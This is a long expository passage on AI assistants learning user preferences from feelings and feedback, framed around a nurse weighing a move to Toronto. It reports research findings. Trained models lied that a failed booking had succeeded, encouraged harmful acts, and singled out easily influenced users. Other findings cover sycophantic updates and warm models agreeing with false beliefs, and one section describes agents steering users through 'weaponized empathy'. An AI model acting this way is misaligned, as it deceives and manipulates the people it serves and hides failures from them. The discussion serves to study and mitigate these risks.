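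Whatever an agent does based on its conclusions, some reward function that fits everything it has seen would make its losses at least half as large as the worst possible.

People infer what others want all the time, though, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and an agent also needs some to infer what people want.

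### Regret and relief as an assumption

One candidate is that people tend to regret choices that served them badly and feel relieved about choices that served them well. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "regret" in a technical sense, for the value a person loses by not acting in the best way:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V_R^*(s)$ is the most the person could expect to get from situation $s$, judged by $R$, and $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is what they can expect given how they behave. The normative assumption would be that the feeling of regret roughly tracks this quantity. It makes a different prediction for each explanation of the nurse's behaviour:

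| Explanation | When she loses value | Predicted feelings |
|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing and acts from habit | Never | No regret about anything |
| She always does what she wants most | Never | No regret about anything |
| She always does what she wants least | Always | Regret about everything |
| She wants to ring but falls asleep | When she misses a call | Regret about missed calls only |
| She wants to avoid ringing | When she does ring | Relief about missed calls |

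If she writes "slept through it again, I feel awful" after a missed call and sounds pleased after a call she made, only the fourth explanation in the table still fits. No amount of call data alone could have ruled out the others.

They could do so only because of the assumption that regret has its usual meaning. Somebody has to make that assumption, because her message is also behaviour, and some planner would produce the same words in a person who was glad to have missed the call.

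That decision will sometimes be wrong. If the nurse takes a job and the hospital closes the ward a month later, she may regret a choice that was sound given what she knew. She may feel guilty about the missed calls because her family expects them, even if she thinks the expectation is unfair. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in 1995 that people regret their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run, so an agent that read only her first few weeks of messages from Toronto could also overestimate how much she wished she had stayed.

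Regret may also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. In another experiment they cite, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. If an assistant comments on the missed call before the nurse does, it may therefore influence the regret it then records.

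Developers could check whether people who express regret about a missed call are more likely to ring the following week than people who say nothing. A positive result would show that regret helps predict behaviour, but it would not prove that regret reveals what people want, because the later calls have the same competing explanations as the earlier ones. The best available check is probably whether people accept the conclusions after thinking them over.

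### Four uses of salience

Regret and relief count for or against an outcome, but emotional salience only indicates that a topic matters, so an assistant needs other evidence to learn what the person wants. An assistant can use salience in at least four ways.

An assistant can weight evidence by emotional salience, so that a message about a charged topic changes its estimate of the user's preferences more than a message about a trivial one does. Misjudging the salience distorts the estimate.

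Salience can also determine which topics a profile covers. After a user makes one remark about her mother, the system could add the line "mother's illness seems to matter; effect on plans unknown" to her profile. A mistake only adds an unnecessary line that she can delete. Memory systems that keep emotionally intense events already work somewhat like this, though there is little evidence that selecting for emotion helps.

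Salience helps an agent decide what to ask by helping it judge how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an agent has to book a weekend for a user's interview. Booking the right weekend gains 2 points, booking the wrong one loses 2, and asking loses 1. Under the rule for when to act without asking, the agent needs to be more than 75% confident to book. If one of the weekends might clash with her mother's operation and a mistake would lose 18 points, it needs to be more than 95% confident. An agent that is 85% sure should therefore book in the first case and ask in the second. If the agent overestimates the stakes, the user has to answer one unnecessary question.

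Finally, a developer can use the user's emotional reaction as the reward and train the assistant to produce more of it. The reaction then becomes the assistant's goal, rather than evidence of what the user wants. An error in reading feelings can then change how the assistant behaves toward all its users.

### Turning sentiment into reward weights

The clearest method for using feelings as evidence comes from Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*. A teacher comments on what a learner has done, and the learner tries to work out what the teacher wants. The method assumes that the teacher's wants consist of a weight $w$ for each feature of the situation. It then models the sentiment $\zeta$ of a message as the sum of the weights of the features the message is about, plus noise:

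$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}^{\top}w,\ \sigma^2)$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}$ records which features those are, and finding them is the hard part. It depends on the form of the feedback:

- Evaluative feedback, such as "great letter", is about everything in the letter.
- Imperative feedback, such as "you should have opened with the night shifts", is about the features of what the learner should have done.
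- Descriptive feedback, such as "I don't like sounding desperate", names the feature directly.

Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs of people play a game. In each pair, the learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing what they were worth, and the teacher, who did know, sent messages after each of ten rounds. Teachers gave evaluative feedback in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%. They tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

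The researchers then had 148 new participants each teach one of three programs. The "literal" program, which followed the method above, earned an average of 34.7% of the highest possible score, and a neural network trained on messages from the first experiment earned 35.0%. The "pragmatic" program earned 42.8%, close to the 44.3% for human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

The pragmatic program added two rules to the literal one. If a teacher mentioned a feature without apparent sentiment, as in "pink circles", the program counted the mention as positive. After each message, it also lowered the weights of all the features the teacher had not mentioned. Silence is informative in this game because the teacher is trying to tell the learner what matters, but the nurse isn't trying to teach her assistant anything. After three weeks of letters and dishes, a program with the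 second rule would put the probability that she cared about her mother near zero.

Sumers and colleagues gave every message the same noise variance, so they did not weight messages by salience. To add it, a developer could multiply a message's precision, which is one divided by its noise variance, by a factor $k$. For a message about a single feature, the new estimate of the weight is

$$\mu' = \frac{\mu/\tau^2 + k\,\zeta/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2 + k/\sigma^2}$$

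where $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ are the mean and variance of the estimate before the message. Suppose the feature is living within easy reach of home. The assistant starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise variance is also 1. The nurse writes happily about a direct flight from Toronto, and the assistant scores the sentiment at 0.8. With $k = 1$, the estimate moves to 0.4. If the assistant judges the topic highly salient and triples the precision, it moves to 0.6. The variance also falls to 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the assistant is more certain.

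If the salience reading was wrong, that extra certainty makes the estimate harder to correct later. Suppose she was just in a good mood, and a week later she writes a message about living near home that is as negative as the first was positive. The assistant gives this one the ordinary weight. If both messages had equal weight, they would cancel out and the estimate would return to 0. Because the first has triple weight, the estimate is still 0.32, and it would take two more negative messages to bring it back to 0.

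Salience can also make the assistant too confident when a user understates her feelings. A program that scores only the wording of "my mum's ill but anyway" might put her sentiment about living near her mother at 0. If it also detects that family illness is usually serious and triples the precision of that score, the estimate stays at 0 and the variance falls to 0.25. The assistant is now more confident that she is indifferent because it detected an important topic. When a user makes a flat remark about a serious subject, salience is a better reason to ask a question than to trust the sentiment score.

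A developer also risks counting the same feeling twice, because strong wording already raises the sentiment score. With equal weights, a message scored at 0.8 moves the estimate four times as far as one scored at 0.2. If the strong wording also triples the precision, the stronger message moves the estimate six times as far. The developer could avoid this by basing the weight on something other than wording, such as how often the nurse returns to a topic unprompted.

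Weighting evidence by emotional salience is still mostly a proposal. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* sounds like a test of it, but this 2026 paper is about artificial agents whose priorities among their own goals shift with the situation. A closer relative is *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which a program learns from people's comparisons of two stretches of behaviour. It gives each step $t$ a weight $w_t$ and scores the whole stretch as

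$$R = \sum_t w_t\, r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the learned reward for that step. The paper cites research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggesting that people judge experiences by a few salient moments. But its weights are guided by how experts behave, and emotion plays no part. An assistant could use emotional salience in the same formula to decide which of its replies made the nurse prefer one conversation to another.

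A developer could directly test whether salience readings help by building three profiles from the same messages: one that weights every message equally, one that weights messages by salience, and one that shuffles the salience weights at random among the messages. If the salience-weighted profile predicted people's later choices better than both of the others, the readings would be adding useful information about their preferences.

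### Learning from what users write next

Most people never rate an assistant's replies, but their next messages often contain implicit feedback, such as a correction or a repeated request. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University introduce a way to train on it called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). They used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o classify the users' messages:

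| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.5% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

Retries with feedback made up 83% of the messages users sent after their fifth. Praise is so rare that a system that relied on it alone would learn very little.

RLHI begins with a persona, a summary of the user's preferences that a model writes from their past conversations. One version of the method, user-guided rewrites, then uses messages in which the user asks for another attempt and says what to change. If the nurse gets a pleading cover letter and replies "make this sound less desperate", the model rewrites the letter. The original and the rewrite become a training pair, with the rewrite as the preferred reply.

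The model learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization, a standard method, with the persona added to the input. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, p_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, p_u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, p_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, p_u)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $p_u$ is the persona, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the rewrite and the original. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy made before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the model responds to the preference. The two models are identical before training, so the loss starts at $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the plainer letter and halves that of the pleading one,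 then with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$. Because the persona is part of the input, the model can learn to write plainly for people like the nurse without doing so for everyone.

The other version, user-based rewards, needs no follow-up message. The model writes 64 replies to a request, and a reward model scores each one given the persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the training pair.

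Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones for 100 users. With training on user-guided rewrites and the persona in its prompt, Llama's share of wins rose from 38.2% to 62.5% on personalisation and from 32.5% to 54.9% overall. Ten people who made similar comparisons preferred the trained versions of Llama to the original 72.6% to 74.0% of the time.

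The best-known result, a 77.9% win rate on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval 2.0, is weaker evidence about learning from conversation because it came from user-based rewards, which don't use follow-up messages. The same training without personas reached 77.0%. User-guided rewrites reached only 35.2%, compared with 34.7% for rewrites that ignored the user's feedback and 20.9% for the original model.

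There are two further reasons for caution. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama recreate the assistant's replies, so the users' follow-ups were responses to ChatGPT's replies rather than Llama's. The preferences they measured across users were also mostly about style. Of 5,000 users, 84.5% preferred a serious tone and 4.9% a casual one. RLHI has shown that a model can learn how the nurse likes her letters written, but whether it could also learn what she wants from the move is untested.

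### Why another study found mixed results

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) were less successful with similar data in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection in which people were mostly testing chatbots. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that GPT-4o mini detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. When it reported feedback, it was right 61% of the time.

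Estimates vary even for how much feedback WildChat contains. In the hand-labelled WildChat conversations, more than 80% of follow-ups contained feedback. Jin and colleagues put the figure at about 38%. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used the model gpt-oss-120b to classify 10,000 follow-ups and found feedback in 18%, nearly all of it negative. The samples and definitions differed. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request or a request for clarification as negative feedback, whereas Peng and colleagues' first count included only explicit feedback. If the nurse writes "can you make it shorter?", she may be criticising the letter or moving to the next stage of the work.

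Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise could make it less safe. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when they read examples, they saw that users often praised a model for answering something it should have refused.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether training on the content of feedback helps. GPT-4o mini wrote new replies to requests where users had complained about the original reply, either with or without seeing the complaint, and smaller models learned to imitate them. On MT-Bench, a test with short questions, using the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons. For example, the small model Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 out of 10 with WildChat complaints and 6.38 without them. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, using the complaint lowered scores in all four. In the worst case, Mistral-7B,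 another small model, scored 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that training a model to infer unstated wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

Filtering is probably the main reason the two studies differ. Jin and colleagues discarded low-quality conversations and any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. User-guided rewrites improved the overall result on real users' conversations by 23.4 points with these filters and 2.5 points without them. Liu and colleagues used no comparable filter when they trained on what users asked for in their complaints.

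Personas also help with preference learning. If one user asks for more detail and another for less, a model without information about each user receives contradictory feedback. With personas, Jin and colleagues' model could learn both preferences. In their tests of user-based rewards, including the persona raised the win rate on personalisation from 52.7% to 61.0%.

The evaluations also measured different things. MT-Bench and WildBench don't judge responses for a particular user, so learning what an individual likes doesn't raise a model's score. On AlpacaEval, which doesn't either, Jin and colleagues also found almost no benefit from the content of the feedback. But in their test on real users' conversations, rewrites that used the feedback won 52.0% of comparisons overall and rewrites that ignored it won 46.3%. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. A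 user's next message seems to help mainly with serving that user, and much less with improving a model in general.

However, filtering can remove real preferences, because a reward model can misclassify an unusual one as noise. Jin and colleagues list feedback that departs from common expectations among the problems filtering should remove. If the reward model gives higher scores to long, enthusiastic letters, it may discard the short, plain one the nurse asked for. The persona should reduce this risk, but only if it already includes her preference for plain letters.

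A few wrong labels can also have a large effect. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on about 186,000 replies graded by how satisfied the user seemed. They corrected 572 labels where a user had complained about a justified refusal. Without those corrections, the model's accuracy at ranking a proper refusal above a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. With the corrections and a step that recovered implicit approval, the model matched or beat several much larger reward models trained on ordinary human comparisons, although it did worse on some tests.

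None of these methods gives extra weight to feedback that comes with strong feeling. A developer could add this to RLHI by multiplying each pair's loss by a salience score, but that would give expressive users more influence over a shared model. If a furious user and a polite user each send ten corrections, and the furious ones count three times as much, the furious user has 75% of the pair's combined influence. The nurse, who plays down what matters to her, would have little influence. Scaling each person's scores to their own average would make this fairer, but it would require enough messages from each person to estimate that average.

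### Training on the reaction itself

Of the ways to use emotional salience, treating an emotional reaction as the reward has the most evidence from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a team at Meta trained its chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users add to only about 0.1% of replies. The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart, then combined its scores with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

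The reward model was a good forecaster. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when the company tried each version on real users. The researchers then compared chatbots trained with different weights on hearts, using at least a million prompts for each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | -4% |
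| 0.3 | +28% | -16% |

The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, at about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Most of the extra hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful. At the higher weight, it also began to say goodbye unnecessarily, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat.

A heart is strong evidence that someone liked a reply at that moment, but of little else. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Companies therefore have a reason to value hearts, but the finding doesn't show that the chatbot was helping those users with what mattered to them. The nurse might give a heart to a warm message about her mother and none to the dull reply that found her a cheap flight home.

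More recent work rewards a change in feeling. *EmoLLM* (2026) describes a model trained partly on how much the user's emotional state improves over a whole conversation:

$$R_{\text{emo}} = \hat{e}_{\text{final}} - \hat{e}_{\text{initial}}$$

Both terms are predictions of the user's state rather than the user's own ratings, so any error in reading emotion becomes part of the reward. Other rewards penalise unsupported claims and inconsistent reasoning, but the emotional reward would still favour distracting the nurse from her mother's illness if that cheered her up.

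In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 crowd workers reading chatbots' replies, and asked the workers which replies they preferred. Reward models that used only the text predicted these preferences with about 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Mouse data was more useful than gaze data, partly because people have to scroll through long replies.

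These signals measure attention, not emotion, and people may linger over a reply because it confuses them. But the design would suit emotional salience well, because it used reading behaviour only to help predict the workers' stated preferences, which remained the target. An assistant could likewise treat the nurse's irritation or relief as a clue to which letter she would choose, and keep checking those clues against the letters she sends.

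## What goes wrong when an assistant learns from users' feelings?

An assistant that learns from how its users feel can raise its score by helping them with what matters to them, since people tend to feel better when things go well. But it is often easier to raise the score by cheering them up directly.

Suppose the nurse comes off a night shift and asks whether her application to the Toronto hospital is ready to send. She has left out her registration status, which the hospital requires. The assistant could flatter her by calling the letter wonderful or help her by pointing out the omission. Suppose also that getting an interview would improve her mood by 20 points.

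| | Flattering reply | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mood on reading it | +2 | -1 |
| Chance of an interview | 10% | 40% |
| Expected change in mood from the interview | +2 | +8 |
| Total after a month | +4 | +7 |

The flattering reply scores 3 points higher on her immediate reaction, but the useful one scores 3 points higher in total. Training on immediate reactions makes replies like the flattering one more likely, even if the model has no intention of flattering her.

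In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward based almost entirely on a simulated user's emotion. DeepSeek-V3 played a user with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention, and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The reward was the final score divided by 100. The model was prompted to improve its friend's mood or to become closer to them. Its average score on a benchmark of similar conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, about level with GPT-4o. Empty reassurance may not always have scored well, because the simulated users had goals of their own. But DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the test, and the conversations ended before any advice could have bad results.

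Feng and colleagues' system for task-oriented dialogue produces several replies to the same message, a simulated user reacts to each, and a reply earns credit for doing better than the others. Because the user is in the same mood before every reply, that mood doesn't skew the comparison, but the method would still favour flattering the nurse.

A developer could ask the nurse for her opinion of the reply later, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, gives this remedy some support. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got more thumbs-up than usual, but ratings fell below the usual level once users had acted on distorted judgments. However, the nurse can revise her opinion only if she learns what went wrong, and hospitals seldom explain rejections. The useful reply would also fail 60% of the time, so the developer would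 need results from many users to see that it was better.

An assistant rewarded for how a user feels after a month has the whole month to influence those feelings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation. They saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, but the training was too unstable to settle whether more steps make such behaviour worse.

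### Manipulation learned from feedback

In their main experiments, Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been safety-trained, on ratings from simulated users. They chose situations in which a bad reply could earn a good rating. In one, a user asked for a booking and the tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

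The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who read 30 of these conversations chosen at random would have a 55% chance of seeing no susceptible user. An assistant with a long-term profile has much better clues. A line such as "wants reassurance after night shifts" could help it support the nurse, but could also mark her as someone who gives high ratings for reassurance.

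Filtering the training data helped only partly. When GPT-4o mini removed conversations it classified as harmful, the model in the booking task stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the data, improved the model's results on safety tests but hardly reduced the harmful encouragement. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original.

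Experiments with simulated users can't show how often this would happen with real ones, and the researchers picked situations where they expected trouble. But the experiments do show that a developer should test a model with users who differ in how easily it can influence them, because a model can behave well on average and may still treat the 2% who are easily influenced badly.

### The GPT-4o update

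A milder version of the problem reached the public through an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Because several changes went out at once, nobody can tell from the episode how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused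 too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, and their ratings and usage suggested they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. It has since promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when trials with users look good.

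How much people prefer agreement seems to depend on who is rating and what they are rating. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair the conflict, yet they rated the advice higher and trusted the model more.

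In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found only a weak preference for agreement in three large collections of human ratings. In the collection with the largest gap, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral claims, visitors to the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while annotators in a five-country project on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Developers can therefore reduce the pressure to flatter by choosing who rates the replies, but they then learn less from the user whose preferences the assistant is supposed to serve.

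### Warmth and error

An assistant can also become less accurate without any reward for feelings, just by learning to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, turned chatbot replies from real conversations into warmer versions that were meant to keep the same content. They trained five models on these, including GPT-4o, then asked questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The warm models made more errors than the originals, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a wrong belief:

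| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. Training three of the models to give cold, concise replies instead left their error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower, so the training process itself doesn't explain the warm models' errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that simply instructing two models to be warm had a less consistent effect, but still raised errors by up to 14 points when users stated a wrong belief.

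Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Wang and colleagues report that their comforting model largely kept its mathematics and coding ability, but it could still have the problem that Ibrahim and colleagues found. An assistant that detects the nurse's sadness and becomes warmer could be least reliable when she asks whether her mother's symptoms are serious.

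As a precaution, developers can let an assistant use its reading of a user's mood to choose its tone, but keep that reading out of the reward. However, their written criteria for grading replies can still reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into instructions for a model that grades replies. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, yet the instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

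The researchers then trained a small Llama model separately on instructions for each of 20 values and on instructions for each value's opposite. For every value, the model trained to promote it agreed inappropriately more often than the model trained on its opposite, by 3 points on average. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to cause this problem. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Developers who keep mood scores out of the reward still need to check their grading criteria for values that could increase it.

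### Profiles and sycophancy

A stored profile can make a model more agreeable without further training. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from 38 students, who sent about 90 requests each. They then gave models ten accounts of everyday conflicts from an internet forum and asked whether the writer had been in the wrong. Forum members had decided in each case that the writer was. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it suggested no fault on the writer's part.

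| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the user's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

A short profile had a much larger effect on these models than the chats it summarised. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, with a 25-point rise from the chats and no significant change from the profile. GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either.

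Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with synthetic users and 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase across the 14 models ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Claude 4.6 Opus's small increase suggests that developers can prevent most of the effect.

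An assistant that infers a user's political views more accurately may mirror them more. Jain and colleagues also asked two models to explain political issues, and participants rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. Access to a participant's chats brought a model's explanations closer to the participant's views only when the model could infer those views correctly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving a profile out when a task calls for correction or disagreement. If the nurse asks whether she was wrong to throw out her flatmate's pans, the assistant could reach a judgment without her profile and use the profile only to decide how to word it. This wouldn't work for advice about the March start date, which has to take her mother's illness into account to be good.

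Developers can also test for sycophancy about past events. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions about plausible events that are not in the assistant's memory, to test whether the model agrees that they happened. If an assistant agreed that the nurse had already told it about her registration, it might never point out that the registration was missing from her application.

### How a profile can confirm itself

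An assistant's profile of a user shapes its replies, which in turn shape the evidence it later uses to update the profile. Suppose the nurse's profile wrongly describes her as driven by ambition. The assistant keeps presenting Toronto as a career step, she answers in the same terms, and the next update is based on more messages about her career.

Let $a$ be the share of her messages that would express ambition if the assistant had no influence on her, and $p$ the share that the profile predicts. Let $e$ measure how far she follows the assistant's lead, from 0 to 1. The share in her new messages is then

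$$x = (1-e)\,a + e\,p$$

If $a$ is 30%, $p$ is 70% and $e$ is 0.8, then 62% of her messages express ambition. The profile seems wrong by 8 points but is really wrong by 40. If the assistant moves its estimate halfway toward the new messages each week, the error is still 24 points after five weeks. With no influence, it would be about 1 point.

Few people would follow an assistant's lead that closely, and with $e$ at 0.2 the error would fall to 3 points in the same time. But months of talk about her career could also make the nurse more ambitious. In that case $a$ moves toward $p$, and the profile becomes accurate because the assistant acted on it.

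There is evidence of a similar loop within single conversations. *Who's in Charge?* used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025. It found severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality in only 0.076% of them, but moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Conversations that risked distorting a user's picture of reality most often did so because the assistant validated what the user already believed, often about what another person thought or felt. Users then tended to build on the reply, and the potential for distortion usually grew. If the assistant agrees that the nurse's flatmate is "clearly a narcissist", the nurse may treat his next dirty plate as further proof, and a stored profile could carry that judgment into later conversations.

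*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results from a five-day trial by researchers at Google DeepMind. The 992 participants discussed relationships every day with one of three versions of a model. One version had access to earlier sessions, one had a description of the person from a survey, and one had neither. People in all three groups felt closer to the model over time, and personalisation made no significant difference to closeness or to how many impossible suggestions they accepted in a final task.

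However, the amount of personal information people shared grew faster with the version that remembered, which would give an assistant more information for building a profile. The researchers had also told all versions not to heighten users' emotions, after the model sometimes did so in a pilot. An assistant without that instruction might do worse, and five days is too short to test a loop that develops over months.

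An assistant could check for this kind of loop by occasionally replying without the profile and comparing what the nurse then writes with what the profile predicts. Those replies would be less tailored to her, and she might still repeat ideas from earlier conversations. Yun and colleagues add that a profile can record a passing state, such as one participant's exam stress, as a lasting trait, and that people may start to see themselves that way. They suggest prompts such as "what changed since last week?", which would at least let the nurse say that the profile is out of date.

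### "Weaponized empathy" and persuasion

Someone could also deliberately use an assistant's understanding of a person to steer them or extract information from them. Yun and colleagues warn of this as "weaponized empathy." For example, an agent whose owner earns commission from a recruiter might tell the nurse that it knows how hard it is to be far from her mother, then recommend the recruiter's job in a nearby town. This would appeal to something she values, whether or not the job was good for her. Of the 20 participants in the study, 17 were concerned about companies creating value profiles.

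It is unclear how much a profile would add to such a pitch. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which models tried to change the minds of 76,977 people in Britain on political issues. Giving the model information about the person, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, moved people only 0.43 points further on a 100-point scale. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Models told to use moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's moral values, did worse than those told simply to be persuasive.

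Training on people's reactions increased persuasiveness more than personalisation did. The researchers built a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change someone's mind, then used it to select the most persuasive of at least 12 candidates. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A system that learns from reactions may therefore be more dangerous for political persuasion than one that only knows a person's values. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also attributes AI's advantage to how much information it can supply quickly. After coaching, human experts could match a model limited to human speed and message length.

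*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages matched to people's personalities or values worked better than generic ones, but also large studies that found little benefit. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse. A manipulator with a badly inferred profile might therefore do better with a generic message.

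*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists personalisation, including to moral values, among the topics that need more research. The persuasion experiments also provide little evidence about an agent that has known someone for months, can choose when to try to persuade them and decides which jobs they see.

Yun and colleagues propose separating supportive content from suggestions and letting users see the model's reasoning. The nurse could then at least tell sympathy from a sales pitch. But the reasoning may not reveal why the model made a suggestion. Williams and colleagues found that a manipulative model's reasoning almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. An outside auditor could instead compare the jobs the agent shows the nurse with those it shows for the same request when no recruiter pays commission.

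## How should conflicts between inferred values be resolved?

Even a profile with no errors in it can support opposite pieces of advice. Suppose the hospital in Toronto offers the nurse a job that starts in March, and her assistant has correctly inferred that she wants to run her own life and that she wants to look after her mother. One of these values is a reason to accept and the other is a reason to refuse. Conflicts can also arise between different kinds of evidence about her, or between her and other people:

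| Conflict | The nurse's case |
|---|---|
| Two of her values | She wants to run her own life and to look after her mother |
| Her words and her behaviour | She says family comes first but often misses her Sunday call home |
| A present wish and a considered one | After a bad shift she wants to resign by email at once, but in calmer moments she wants to leave on good terms |
| An inferred value and an instruction | Her profile ranks caring first, and she tells her agent to accept the March date |
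| Her wishes and other people's interests | She wants to leave the flat this week, and her flatmate would have to pay the whole rent |

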